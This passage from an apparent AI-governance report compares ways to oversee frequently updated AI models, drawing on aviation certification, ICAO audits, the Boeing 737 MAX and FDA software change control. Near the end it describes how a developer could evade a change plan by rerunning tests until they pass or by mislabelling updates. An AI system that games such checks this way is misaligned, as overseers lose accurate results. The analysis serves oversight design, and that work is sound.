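The rules on design changes are even more useful. Under American regulations, a change is minor if it has no appreciable effect on weight, balance, structural strength, reliability, operational characteristics or anything else that affects airworthiness. Every other change is major. The maker can get a minor change approved through a method the FAA has already accepted, without first submitting its data. For a major change, it must submit the data and show that the altered design meets the rules. If a change is so extensive that the FAA would have to investigate almost the whole aircraft again, the maker must apply for a new type certificate.

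A changed design normally has to meet the rules in force when the manufacturer applies for approval. But parts can stay under older rules if the change does not affect them, or if upgrading them would be impractical or add little to safety. A manufacturer can keep using one certificate for half a century this way.

This test is based on a change's effect, so changing a single line of flight-control code can be major and a new cabin layout minor. An AI regulator could adopt it with little change. The difficulty is that someone, usually the manufacturer's own engineer, has to predict the effect before the change goes into service.

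The FAA does not have enough engineers to examine everything itself. Congress has long allowed it to authorize outsiders, including a manufacturer's employees, to make findings on its behalf. Boeing has held such an authorization as a company since 2009. It pays the people in the unit that does this work, but they act for the FAA when they do it.

The authority continues to oversee a design after approving it. A manufacturer must report certain kinds of failure within 24 hours of establishing that one has occurred. If the FAA finds an unsafe condition that probably exists in other aircraft of the same design, it issues an airworthiness directive, and nobody may fly the aircraft except as the directive allows. ICAO's standards require the country that approved the design to pass such information to every country where aircraft of that type are registered. A failure report is an event trigger,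 so it starts a review only after something has gone wrong.

### Why ICAO gave up its six-year cycle

ICAO began with voluntary assessments in 1996 and gave the full report only to the state concerned. The assessors found so many weaknesses that the members agreed to compulsory audits, which started in January 1999 as the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme. According to ICAO's *Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Manual* (2011), the members extended the audits in 2005 to all the safety-related annexes of the convention and agreed that each state would be audited at least once every six years. ICAO carried out about 40 audits a year until that cycle ended in December 2010. After a two-year transition, a "continuous monitoring approach" fully replaced the cycle in January 2013.

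*A New Approach* (Donoghue, 2010), written from the Montreal conference that backed the new system, reported that the six-year audit cycle was expensive and gave every state the same attention, although some hardly needed it and others needed far more. These reasons for replacing it had little to do with the speed of change. The states that worried ICAO most had low scores, many accidents and fast-growing traffic. Henry Gourdji, who ran the audits, said that ICAO could not have returned to a state within the six years even with enough staff. He objected that a fixed timetable wastes inspectors, and an AI agency that had to visit every developer yearly would soon have the same complaint.

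Under the new system each state appoints a coordinator, who files information through a website and is supposed to keep it current:

- a questionnaire on the state's aviation activity, such as how many aircraft it has registered;
- a list of the places where its rules depart from ICAO's standards;
- its own answers to the questions that auditors would ask;
- plans for correcting the faults that earlier audits found, with evidence of progress.

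ICAO also uses information from elsewhere, including accident figures and the results of American and European spot checks on foreign aircraft, to build a risk profile of each state and decide what to do next. It can run a full audit, audit one area, send a mission to check whether the state has fixed a known problem, or demand documents. A significant change in a state's aviation system can prompt a visit.

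States file information on a website that they update whenever they like, which is far from standing access. ICAO's *Evolution of the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme (USOAP) Continuous Monitoring Approach* (2025) explains that ICAO collects this information but does not validate it. ICAO uses the filings to choose which states to visit and what to look at there. Other states cannot see most of the filings without the filing state's consent. In this report's terms, ICAO combines voluntary reporting, event triggers and irregular inspections.

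The inspections have also become less frequent. ICAO (2025) counted 97 activities under the programme between 2022 and 2024, but 14 were workshops and only 36 were full audits. That is 12 full audits a year, compared with about 40 under the old cycle. At that rate, ICAO would need 16 years to audit all 193 members. Six audits of narrower scope, 15 missions and 16 remote document reviews partly made up for the shortfall. ICAO postponed ten activities at the request of the states involved. It can now respond to such requests by demanding information and, if necessary, raising a formal safety concern.

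Shortages of money and staff explain part of this. ICAO's regular budget has had no nominal growth, experienced staff are retiring, and the programme borrows many of its auditors from member states. Its list of qualified auditors and experts has 114 names. The Express Tribune reported that for the American audit, ICAO planned to send 12 auditors from 10 countries for two weeks, with 790 questions.

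### How quickly a good score goes stale

Auditors score each state on "effective implementation", roughly the percentage of applicable questions on which it does satisfactorily. The world average was 67.71 percent at the end of 2024. Of the 187 states that ICAO had audited by then, 133 scored at least 60 percent.

States score lowest on the ongoing parts of oversight. ICAO divides a state's oversight into eight elements, such as having an aviation law, issuing licences and supervising licence holders afterwards. The three weakest were resolving safety problems (57.14 percent), surveillance (63.07) and qualified technical staff (63.21). ICAO's *Our latest Safety Report spotlights aviation’s progress and its most urgent challenge* puts the average for 2025 at 69 percent but lists the same three weaknesses. States find it easier to pass a law than to keep supervising the people it covers. This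 is a bad sign for AI, where most problems would arise after approval.

ICAO's figures also allow a rough estimate of how much a score drifts between audits. In the audits of 2022 to 2024, 25 scores rose, by an average of 11.16 points, and 17 fell, by an average of 16.98. The rises and falls nearly cancel out, but scores moved by about 13.5 points on average in one direction or the other. Some of that movement may reflect changes to the questions, and the states are not a random sample, because ICAO picks them partly for their risk. Still, an old score is a poor guide to a state's present oversight, even though ministries change far more slowly than AI models.

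Auditors raise a "significant safety concern" when a state creates an immediate danger by letting an airline or other licence holder operate without meeting the minimum requirements. ICAO asks the state to act at once, and tells all its other members if the state cannot show in time that it has done so. The threat of disclosure does not always work. At the end of 2024, nine such concerns remained open in six states, and one dated from 2018.

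The audits' contribution to safety is hard to measure. The number of fatal accidents since 1999 is well below what ICAO projected from the lowest accident rate of the previous 25 years, but ICAO also credits several other efforts, and the comparison cannot separate their effects. Donoghue reported that states with poor audit results tended to be in the regions with the worst accident records. This supports the idea that auditors measure something real, although poverty could explain both the audit results and the accidents.

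New Zealand, Australia and Canada want ICAO to base its audits more on risk. New Zealand's *A Greater Performance- and Risk-Based Approach to ICAO Audit Programmes* argues that rigid requirements may not fit a country's circumstances, and suggests longer intervals or narrower audits where the risk looks lower. This makes sense for stretching a small budget, but the US case is a reason for caution. The United States scored 91.13 percent in 2007 and had its next audit in July 2024, according to the briefing slides *USOAP Audit of the U.S.* The FAA approved the Boeing 737 MAX between those audits, which were almost 17 years apart.

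### The 737 MAX

Boeing's first 737 received its type certificate in 1967. In 2012 Boeing applied to have the 737 MAX approved as an amendment to that certificate. Airlines wanted their pilots to move between old and new versions with little extra training. The US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found in its final report on the aircraft, published in September 2020, that Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the MAX needed simulator training. Boeing therefore had a reason to make its changes look small long before anyone classified them.

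The MAX had larger engines, mounted further forward, which tended to push the nose up in some steep manoeuvres. Boeing countered this with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by moving the stabilizer, the small horizontal wing on the tail. In the original design, MCAS worked only at high speed, needed two kinds of measurement to trigger it, and could move the stabilizer by about 0.6 degrees.

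Flight tests in early 2016 showed a similar handling problem at low speed. Boeing extended MCAS to deal with it, dropped one of the two measurements and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. The software could now act repeatedly on a single faulty sensor. Formally, this was a revision to a function the FAA already knew about.

The inspector general of the US Department of Transportation reported in 2020 that the FAA's flight-test staff knew Boeing had expanded MCAS, but key certification engineers and the officials who decided on pilot training said they had not known. The FAA had also agreed to Boeing's request to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

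Delegation made the problem with MCAS easier to miss. A few dozen FAA staff oversaw about 1,500 people in Boeing's authorized unit. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey cited by the House committee, 39 percent of the unit members who replied said they had felt undue pressure. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, concluded in October 2019 that Boeing's certification documents had never evaluated MCAS as one complete function. Brundage and colleagues call this kind of mistake an "abstraction error", in which an auditor examines a part in isolation and draws a conclusion about the whole. They worry about it in AI because a model, its software and its operators can be dangerous together even if each is safe on its own.

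Boeing's engineers had also assumed that pilots would quickly recognize an unwanted push from MCAS and correct it. The NTSB pointed out in September 2019 that Boeing had tested this assumption without the other alarms that a failed sensor would set off at the same time. The House committee found that in 2012 one of Boeing's test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic.

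On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air MAX crashed off Indonesia after a wrongly calibrated sensor triggered MCAS, and all 189 people on board died. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed near Addis Ababa, killing 157 more.

In a sense, the event trigger worked after the first crash. The FAA issued an emergency directive nine days later, reminding pilots of an existing procedure without mentioning MCAS. In December its analysts estimated that there could be as many as 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed the software. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix, and the second crash came 132 days after the first. China grounded the MAX the next day, the European Union the day after that, and the United States on 13 March.

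Investigators disagree about how much else went wrong. Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors, including poor maintenance records, and American and French investigators said the Ethiopian report paid too little attention to how the crew handled the aircraft. These disputes concern who was to blame for each crash, not the approval. Boeing had greatly strengthened a function after the first safety analysis, and the officials responsible for approving it had not taken the change into account.

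Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. Manufacturers now have to tell the FAA about any system that moves the flight controls without a command from the pilot, and update it as the design changes. The FAA has to approve the individual members of a manufacturer's authorized unit, and check the manufacturer's assumptions about pilots' reactions before it delegates approval of a critical feature. The act also told the FAA to evaluate changes at the level of the whole aircraft, in an attempt to catch a series of modest changes that add up to a large one.

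The FAA let the MAX fly again in November 2020, after 20 months. EASA did its own review and waited another ten weeks. By then the FAA was inspecting each new MAX itself before issuing the plane's airworthiness certificate. In September 2025 it began letting Boeing issue some of the certificates again. After a disaster, regulators take back work they had delegated, but they seldom have enough staff to keep doing it.

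An ICAO audit probably would not have caught any of this. Auditors check whether a country has a certification procedure, trained engineers and rules for supervising delegated work, and the United States had all three. They do not re-examine the approval of a particular flight-control function. An audit in 2015, for example, might usefully have shown that the FAA's supervision of Boeing was weak, but it would have come a year before the change that mattered.

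### Certifying countries instead of companies

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose applying this two-level structure to AI. Their International AI Organization would certify countries, not firms or models. Governments would agree on minimum standards for overseeing advanced AI, and each country's regulators would apply them to the companies on its territory. The organization would check whether each country had adequate rules and enforced them. Besides ICAO, the proposal draws on the UN's shipping agency and on the Financial Action Task Force, which assesses countries' controls on money laundering.

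Participating countries would use trade to put pressure on uncertified ones. They would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from an uncertified country, and could also refuse to export specialized chips there. The organization might require such laws for certification. According to Trager and colleagues, this reverses the usual problem with international enforcement, since the bans would apply by default and countries would have to act together to avoid imposing them.

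The FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* (2024) describes a programme in which American officials judge whether another country supervises its airlines to ICAO's standards. Airlines from a country that fails cannot add routes to the United States. Mexico lost its passing rating in May 2021 and regained it in September 2023. One country with a large market can impose this penalty without a Security Council vote, which is an advantage over the nuclear arrangement.

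Other countries used the same power against the United States when most of them closed their airspace to the MAX before the American regulator grounded it. But two crashes had made the danger plain, and an aircraft is easy to turn away. AI models are harder to exclude, because a customs officer cannot see whether an uncertified model helped design a car part, and customers can reach a model over the internet. The restriction on chips looks more practical because there are few suppliers to watch. Even so, a country that hosts the leading developers and has one of the largest markets would have the least to fear from exclusion, and its certificate would matter most.

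The design is also attractive because the organization would seem not to have to keep up with model releases. Its inspectors would look at laws, budgets and staff, which change over years, whether a developer released one model a year or sixteen. Trager and colleagues add that local regulators could respond quickly to violations, and that countries with leading companies would worry less about secrets leaking to an international body.

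If an international agency certified countries rather than models, national regulators would still have to judge every update. A certificate would then be about as reliable as the regulator's ability to keep up. ICAO's audits suggest that national authorities lack qualified staff and continuing surveillance, and the Boeing 737 MAX shows that even a highly rated authority can lose track of a single product. Certifying a country whose AI regulator had twenty engineers would give other countries a false sense of security.

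Trager and colleagues partly anticipate the problem. The organization they propose could monitor companies directly for countries that ask, which would help a small country with one or two AI companies and no inspectors. But the countries with the most advanced developers, where a weak regulator would do the most damage, are the least likely to ask because they are concerned about secrets. Brundage and colleagues suggest a similar approach within one country, in which a public body audits the auditors and can withdraw their accreditation. This also has two layers, and the outcome still depends on the quality of the auditors.

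A finding about a country is also weak evidence about any particular company. ICAO's *Safety Audit Results* warns that a significant safety concern does not necessarily mean a fault in any airline or aircraft. Under a similar system for AI, a careful developer could lose its export market because of its government's failings, while a careless one could trade freely under a good government's certificate.

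### The invented case under aviation rules

On day 42, the outcome depends on who decides how important the sixth update is. Suppose the regulator has delegated that decision, as the FAA does, and the developer's staff classify the update as minor. The developer releases it on schedule, and the regulator learns of the weaker safeguard from a spot check or an incident. If an attacker did serious harm on day 60 and the regulator moved as fast as the FAA did after the Lion Air crash, it would issue an order on day 69. By then the safeguard would have been weak for 27 days, and the order might only tell customers to be careful.

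If the staff class the update as major, it waits until the regulator has reviewed the data. That eliminates the detection delay but requires reviewers. If each review took 30 days, four more weekly updates would be ready before the regulator finished reviewing the sixth, and some of them might repair faults. Aviation can tolerate long reviews because manufacturers do not redesign airliners every week.

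A sensible rule for AI would treat any change that could weaken a safeguard as major by default, but let developers release urgent repairs before approval if they notify the regulator the same day. The developer could then call the day-42 update minor only by claiming that it did not affect the safeguard, and a tester could check that claim. The rule would still need the comparison with day 0, much like the whole-aircraft evaluation that Congress ordered after the MAX.

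Aviation's approach would handle model B better. A manufacturer needs an experimental certificate before a new aircraft's first flight, not just approval before it goes on sale. Under the certificate, test flights must take place over open water or thinly populated land with little other traffic, and the aircraft cannot carry paying passengers. FAA pilots join the test programme later, once the agency has reviewed the manufacturer's results. With a similar permit for AI, the regulator would learn about B before day 70, at least ten weeks before its release, and could limit what B may do in the meantime.

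A test flight serves mainly to test the aircraft, whereas a developer uses a new model internally because it is useful. The model may write the company's code or help train the next model, which is closer to an aircraft maker hauling its own freight in an uncertified prototype. Test flights can also be kept over open water, away from people, but a company network has no equivalent safe area. The permit would have to create one, for example by denying B internet access and any role in changing safety systems until the regulator had seen test results. Developers would object to the delay, which would be longer with a smaller regulator.

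An international organization modelled on ICAO would not learn of either event as it happened. At 12 full audits a year for 193 countries, each country would wait about 16 years between audits, long enough for a developer releasing a model every 140 days to produce more than 40 successors to model A. An AI organization could audit each country more often, since only a few have developers at the frontier. With the same 12 audits a year and six such countries, it could visit each one every six months. It would then reach the developer's home country by about day 180 at the latest, 40 days after B went on sale, and its auditors would ask how the regulator had classified the update on day 42.

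## Licensing the developer: the FDA's software pilot and its AI counterparts

Certifying a country still leaves its regulator to judge every update to every model. A process licence would remove much of that work by letting an approved developer make many changes on its own. Aviation regulators do this for factories through production certificates, but they still have to approve each aircraft design. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices as well as drugs, tried for five years to go further with the makers of medical software.

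### The Pre-Cert pilot

Congress created the current system for regulating medical devices in 1976. It sorts devices into three classes by how much control they need, and a manufacturer generally has to apply to the FDA again before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Software makers constantly update their products, often to fix security flaws, so the rule can delay fixes as well as new features.

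In July 2017 the FDA launched the Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) pilot. The idea, as the FDA put it that autumn, was to look at the developer rather than primarily at the product. An archived page, FDA's *Digital Health Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Program*, lists four parts:

- an "excellence appraisal" of the company;
- a decision about what kind of review a particular product needed;
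- a streamlined review before the product went on sale;
- monitoring of how it performed in use.

A company that passed the appraisal could send the FDA less information about each product, and the agency was considering whether some products could skip review altogether.

The FDA chose nine of the more than 100 companies that expressed interest: Apple, Fitbit, Johnson & Johnson, Pear Therapeutics, Phosphorus, Roche, Samsung, Tidepool and Verily. They agreed to show the agency how they developed, tested and maintained software, and to accept site visits, which lasted two days each according to Mezher (2018), in *Companies Reflect on First Steps in Digital Health Pre-Cert Program*. The FDA stopped at nine because, under the Paperwork Reduction Act, a federal agency needs approval from the Office of Management and Budget before it puts the same questions to ten or more people or companies.

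The appraisers looked at twelve aspects of each company, including its leadership, staff, risk management, control of changes, testing and maintenance. They also collected the figures that companies used to monitor themselves. In the final report, *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (FDA, 2022), the agency sorted 250 indicators and metrics into nine categories, such as complaints, defects, security and rollbacks (withdrawn updates).

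The FDA learned more from these figures than from the companies' written procedures alone. A record of withdrawn updates, for instance, shows whether a company follows its procedure for withdrawing faulty ones. The most mature companies could point to occasions when an indicator had led them to improve a process or a device, while less mature ones could show only that they followed their documented procedures. An AI overseer could similarly ask a developer which releases it had delayed or changed because of a test result.

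### Why the FDA ended it

The FDA tested the idea on old applications and tried to test it on new ones. For the old ones, reviewers replaced some of the usual software documents with an account of the company's appraisal. They could work with a brief statement that the company was precertified, or with a full report. A medium-length summary left them with more questions than answers, especially if they had never seen an appraisal. An international agency should expect the same problem, because companies worried about secrets would probably offer that kind of summary.

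For new applications, the FDA planned to compare its normal review with a mock package based on the appraisal, without letting the experiment affect the real decision. It ran into several obstacles:

- The pilot had to use a route for novel devices, called De Novo classification, and few of the nine companies' products qualified.
- Any special conditions the FDA set for one product would also have applied to every later device that claimed to be equivalent, including devices from companies outside the pilot.
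- The agency could not demand information beyond what the law already required, and it struggled to put what the companies volunteered into a common form.
- The early appraisals had no fixed criteria, because the FDA did not want to settle the design too soon, and their results were too vague to support a decision.

In September 2022 the FDA concluded that the approach was not practical under its existing powers and that it would need new legislation. At least one expert had warned early on that the agency lacked the authority and felt vindicated, according to RAPS's *FDA acknowledges shortcomings of Pre-Cert pilot in report*.

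The pilot therefore never showed whether precertified companies make safer software. Its legal obstacles were specific to American law, and a treaty could avoid them. But the FDA also concluded, for reasons unrelated to its legal powers, that appraising a company could not replace reviews of each product's clinical performance and cybersecurity for all moderate-risk devices. It found these reviews particularly valuable for novel and higher-risk ones. The agency was not ready to identify even a group of low-risk devices for which the appraisal would be enough.

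A frontier AI model is novel by definition and possibly high-risk, so it would be a poor candidate for a licence that replaced product review. But the FDA thought an appraisal could shorten reviews by covering what a company's products have in common just once. Similarly, an AI overseer might examine a developer's method of testing filters once a year but would still have to attack each important new filter.

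### Approving changes before they happen

Three months after the final report, Congress gave the FDA a narrower power. A new section of the device law, 515C, lets the agency approve a "predetermined change control plan" together with a device. The manufacturer lists the changes it plans to make and the tests each must pass, and it can then make those changes without applying again. The FDA said in a webinar that the power covers all types of device, not just software.

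For devices that use AI, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (FDA, 2024) divides the plan into three parts:

1. A description of the modifications, including how often the manufacturer expects to make them and whether software will make them automatically.
2. A protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing the update, with a pass mark for each change.
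3. An assessment of the benefits and risks, and of how the tests deal with the risks.

The FDA recommends listing only a few specific changes in the plan, and the device has to keep its original intended use. If the manufacturer does not follow the plan, the device is generally "adulterated" and "misbranded" under American law, and the FDA can have it seized or seek an injunction. Changing the plan itself generally requires a new application.

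The current edition, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (FDA, 2025), issued in August 2025, keeps the same three parts. A manufacturer may propose another approach if it satisfies the law. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum has also issued guidance on predetermined change control plans for software, as the insurer Medmarc noted in *IMDRF Posts Guidance for Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026).

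### One change inside a plan and one outside

The 2024 edition includes a hypothetical example of intensive care software that reads a patient's heart, blood pressure and oxygen signals and sounds an alarm when the patient becomes unstable. The approved plan lets the manufacturer retrain the software on more data to reduce false alarms, as long as its sensitivity, the share of real emergencies it detects, stays within a fixed margin of the original's.

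The FDA leaves the numbers blank, so suppose the original program detects 90 percent of emergencies and the margin is 3 points. The manufacturer must then show that the retrained program detects at least 87 percent, after allowing for chance. If it catches 895 of 1,000 emergencies in the test, its score is 89.5 percent and the 95 percent confidence interval reaches down to 87.6, so it passes. If it catches 179 of 200, the score is again 89.5 percent, but the interval reaches down to 85.3. It fails because a test that small cannot rule out a drop of more than 3 points. If false alarms have also fallen significantly, the manufacturer can release the program that passed to hospitals. The manufacturer updates the labelling, informs users and keeps a record, but does not submit an application to the FDA.

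Now suppose the manufacturer retrains the program, finds that it can also predict instability before it begins, and wants to advertise this. The plan contains no method for testing predictions, so the manufacturer has to file a new application, even though the change looks like an improvement. In another of the FDA's examples, a manufacturer makes a change that is in its plan but has to test it against a different reference standard from the one it promised, so it also needs a new application.

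These plans compare each update with the day 0 version, a feature that would suit AI well and that the nuclear and aviation cases also supported. The plan in the example caps the total loss of sensitivity at 3 points. If each update could instead lose nearly 3 points against the version before it, five updates could lower sensitivity from 90 percent to about 75.

The other is that the pass mark is set before anybody knows the result. Boeing's staff had to judge how important a change was when their employer badly wanted it to be minor. A plan that capped MCAS at 0.6 degrees would have ruled out the later increase to 2.5 degrees, however important anybody thought it was.

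The main weakness is that a plan only covers what its tests measure. In the intensive care example, the FDA hears of the new ability because the manufacturer wants to advertise it. If the manufacturer didn't mention the ability, it could release the same program under the plan as long as the program passed the other tests. An unadvertised ability usually does little harm in a device with one narrow purpose, but a user of a general-purpose model may find a dangerous ability before the developer does.

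The FDA has not settled how to handle devices built on such models. Its discussion paper on generative AI, issued on 18 August 2026, sets no policy (FDA, 2026). The paper recognizes that these devices can change through their underlying models, prompts and guardrails, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026). It raises the possibility of accepting more uncertainty before approval in return for more monitoring afterwards, and of examining devices somewhat as medical schools and hospitals examine and credential doctors.

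Device makers might also have to monitor the general-purpose model underneath their product, according to National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Another company often owns that model and can change it without the device maker's consent. The paper also discusses a file that would describe such a model to reviewers. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reported that filing it would not authorize the model for use in any device, so every device maker would still have to prove its own product safe.

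### Regulating the company that makes the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that frontier AI rules should apply to companies. The trigger might be a company's yearly spending on AI research and development, instead of the computing power used to train a particular model. They think computing thresholds become outdated because developers keep finding ways to make models more capable without a larger training run. Many risks also come from what a company does besides selling a model, such as using it internally or failing to guard the weights. A high spending threshold would exempt start-ups.

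This approach is attractive when models change every few weeks, because the company's duties continue when it replaces one model with another, and nobody has to decide whether the replacement counts as new. But a company below the threshold could still release something dangerous, for example by adapting a model whose weights another company had published. Deciding whom to regulate also leaves open what to check, since a law that applies to companies can still require tests of every model.

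American states have begun to write laws of this kind. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework describing how they manage catastrophic risks, including those from internal use of their models. A developer that breaks its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) points out that the law leaves unclear what counts as a violation. Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual independent audits.

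How much an annual audit can establish depends on the auditor's access. Brundage and colleagues, including Ball and Ramakrishnan, define four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, and only at the highest can they rule out significant deception. The lowest level matches the best current practice. They recommend that leading companies move to the second level soon and consider the top two not yet feasible. For some time, then, a company could show its annual auditors a better process than the one it follows.

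### How often to audit what

A licence could lapse in the way that Brundage and colleagues propose for audit findings. It might remain valid only while the safety filter scores within 2 points of its initial result, the head of safety can block a release, and the developer has deployed no new model. An auditor would then need to recheck each condition about as often as it is likely to fail.

A rough calculation shows how far apart those intervals are. Suppose changes that would undo a finding occur at random, once every M days on average. The chance that the finding still holds after t days is then e^(−t/M), so half of findings have lapsed after 0.69M days and a tenth after about 0.105M days.

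Anthropic's record gives some values for M. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it will apply as its models grow more capable, first appeared in September 2023, and new major versions followed in October 2024 and February 2026. The average interval between versions was 444 days. The dates counted earlier give averages of 22 days between model launches and 2.5 days between changelog entries.

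| What changes | Average gap | Half of findings lapse within | A tenth lapse within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major version of the safety policy | 444 days | 308 days | 47 days |
| New model | 22 days | 15 days | 2 days |
| Any changelog entry | 2.5 days | 2 days | 6 hours |

The table exaggerates the problem, because a new model may leave most findings intact and most changelog entries would not undo any. Smaller policy revisions between major versions have the opposite effect. Still, the models changed about twenty times as often as the policy. A yearly audit is a reasonable way to check a policy, though its finding would have only a 44 percent chance of still holding at the next audit. For models, the time between audits would have to shrink to days. No audit firm can work that fast, so automated monitoring or event triggers would have to replace scheduled audits.

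### How the companies' processes score

The value of a process licence depends on the quality of the developer's process. In a December 2025 assessment, Stelling and colleagues at the research organization SaferAI scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. For each company and criterion, they published a score, the passages it was based on, their reasoning and a suggested improvement.

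Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. A company that adopted the best commitment any of the twelve had made on each criterion would score 54 percent overall (the "peer ceiling" in this table).

| Area | Median score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Treatment of risks | 21% | 54% |
| Identification of risks | 16% | 47% |
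| Analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |

The low median may simply reflect how young AI risk management is, as Stelling and colleagues acknowledge. That is a weaker excuse for governance because, judging by the peer ceiling, a company could improve mostly by copying what others already do. Only Anthropic described a dedicated executive risk officer in detail, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit.

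Other gaps would also make a licence hard to write. Every company scored below 25 percent on stating how much risk it would tolerate, often using words such as "severe" without saying how to measure them. Many used phrases like "may consider" for steps as serious as pausing development. An FDA-style plan needs a pass mark for each change, and an overseer can't enforce one that the company never stated. Most companies also scored near zero on looking for previously unknown risks, so their processes share the main weakness of the change plan.

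These scores describe documents, and a company may be more or less careful in practice than its framework requires. Stelling and colleagues scored whether a commitment was present rather than how good it was, and some of the scoring was subjective. They measured the companies against a model framework that SaferAI's own staff had helped to write, and another assessor might have chosen a different standard.

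### When the developer rewrites the process

On 24 February 2026, about two months after the assessment, Anthropic replaced the framework that had scored highest with a third version of its policy. The new version dropped the pledge to pause development whenever safeguards were inadequate, and Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Anthropic reasoned that if one careful developer stopped alone, less careful ones would set the pace. A licence granted in December on the strength of the pledge would have been based on a commitment that Anthropic had dropped by March.

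Other companies besides Anthropic had loosened their commitments. Stelling and colleagues had already found several revisions that made frameworks weaker or vaguer without a clear justification. Companies did not always publish a log of their changes, so it was hard for outsiders to tell a sensible adjustment from a weakened commitment. California's law partly addresses this by requiring a company that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, though the company does not need anyone's permission to make the change.

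The FDA handles this better. A manufacturer generally needs a new application to change its approved plan, so it cannot lower a pass mark on its own to let its next product through. An AI licence would need the same rule, or the developer could always comply with its process by rewriting it.

Defenders of entity-based regulation can reply that companies change more slowly than models, and Anthropic's 444 days against 22 support this. Security teams and testing systems take years to build and serve one model after another. A rewritten public policy is also much easier to notice than a weakened filter. Anthropic published its new version, and journalists reported on it immediately.

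The reply holds in the ordinary course of business, but companies can also change abruptly. Google completed its purchase of Fitbit, one of the nine participants in the FDA's pilot, in January 2021, while the pilot was still running. Another participant, Pear Therapeutics, filed for bankruptcy in April 2023. A licence would also need to be reviewed after certain events, such as a takeover, a rewritten policy or the departure of the person with authority to stop a release.

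### The invented case under a process licence

The overseer licenses the developer on day 0. If the licence depends only on the company's process, neither the weaker safeguard on day 42 nor the internal use of B on day 70 breaks any condition. A yearly audit would take place on day 365, like the yearly inspection in the first version of the example. Auditors would find the weak safeguard then if they tested it.

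If the developer had since repaired the flaw, auditors would have to find it in the records. An auditor who examined ten of a year's 52 weekly updates at random would have a 19 percent chance of including the sixth. Examining every update that changed a safeguard would work much better, provided the developer had labelled its updates honestly.

A change control plan improves on this considerably, as long as its tests cover the right thing:

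| Arrangement | Overseer learns of the weaker safeguard | Overseer learns of model B |
|---|---|---|
| Licence with a yearly audit | Day 365, after 323 days | Day 365, after 295 days |
| Licence plus a change plan whose tests miss the safeguard | Day 365, after 323 days | When the developer applies to release B |
| Licence plus a change plan whose tests cover the safeguard | Before day 42, if the developer applies for approval of the failed update | When the developer applies to release B |
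| The same, with notice before internal use | Before day 42, on the same condition | Before day 70 |

In the third row, the sixth update fails its test. The developer can fix it or apply for approval, and the weaker safeguard never reaches the public. Model B would be outside any sensible plan, so the developer would have to apply before releasing it. The FDA aims to decide routine device applications within 90 days. If the AI overseer took 90 days and the developer applied on day 70, B could go on sale on day 160 at the earliest, 20 days later than planned. But the FDA's rules concern devices that companies market, so a licence that copied them would let the developer use B internally during the review. An overseer that wanted to hear about B before day 70 would have to require that in the licence.

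Under a change plan, the developer tests its own updates, so all of this assumes that it runs the tests honestly. Even without outright fraud, it could repeat a test until it passed. If a weakened filter had a 10 percent chance of passing by luck, five attempts would give it a 41 percent chance of passing at least once. The overseer would therefore need to receive the result of every run automatically, including failures.

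## The European Union: duties that last as long as the model

Developers of the most capable AI models already have to give test results to one regulator, the European Union (EU)'s AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, doesn't require them to get a licence before release. They decide for themselves whether a model is safe enough to sell, but they must justify that decision to the AI Office and keep the justification up to date.

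### Which models the duties cover

The Act applies to general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks and which other companies build into their products. The heaviest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the law presumes that a model has such risk if training it took more than 10^25 basic calculations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer can argue that its model is not among the most capable, and the Commission can add models below the threshold to this group.

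Developers of these models must evaluate them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. According to Commission guidance quoted in PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, these duties last for the model's whole lifecycle, which begins with the large pre-training run, the long first stage of training. The law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that anything the original developer does to the model afterwards is part of the same lifecycle and never creates a new model. A developer that updates model A every week therefore has the same duties throughout, whatever it calls the updates.

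The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) turned these general duties into procedures and deadlines. Signing is voluntary, but a company that does not sign still has to obey the Act and show the AI Office how it complies by other means. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral have signed, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), and Meta has declined.

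### From training to release

A signatory first writes a framework that describes how it manages risk. The framework must name trigger points at which the developer will run quick, often automated evaluations. The developer chooses these points but must justify them. It can define them by time, training compute, stage of development, the number of people with access, or the model's tools. For example, it might test a model whenever its training compute doubles and again before employees start using it.

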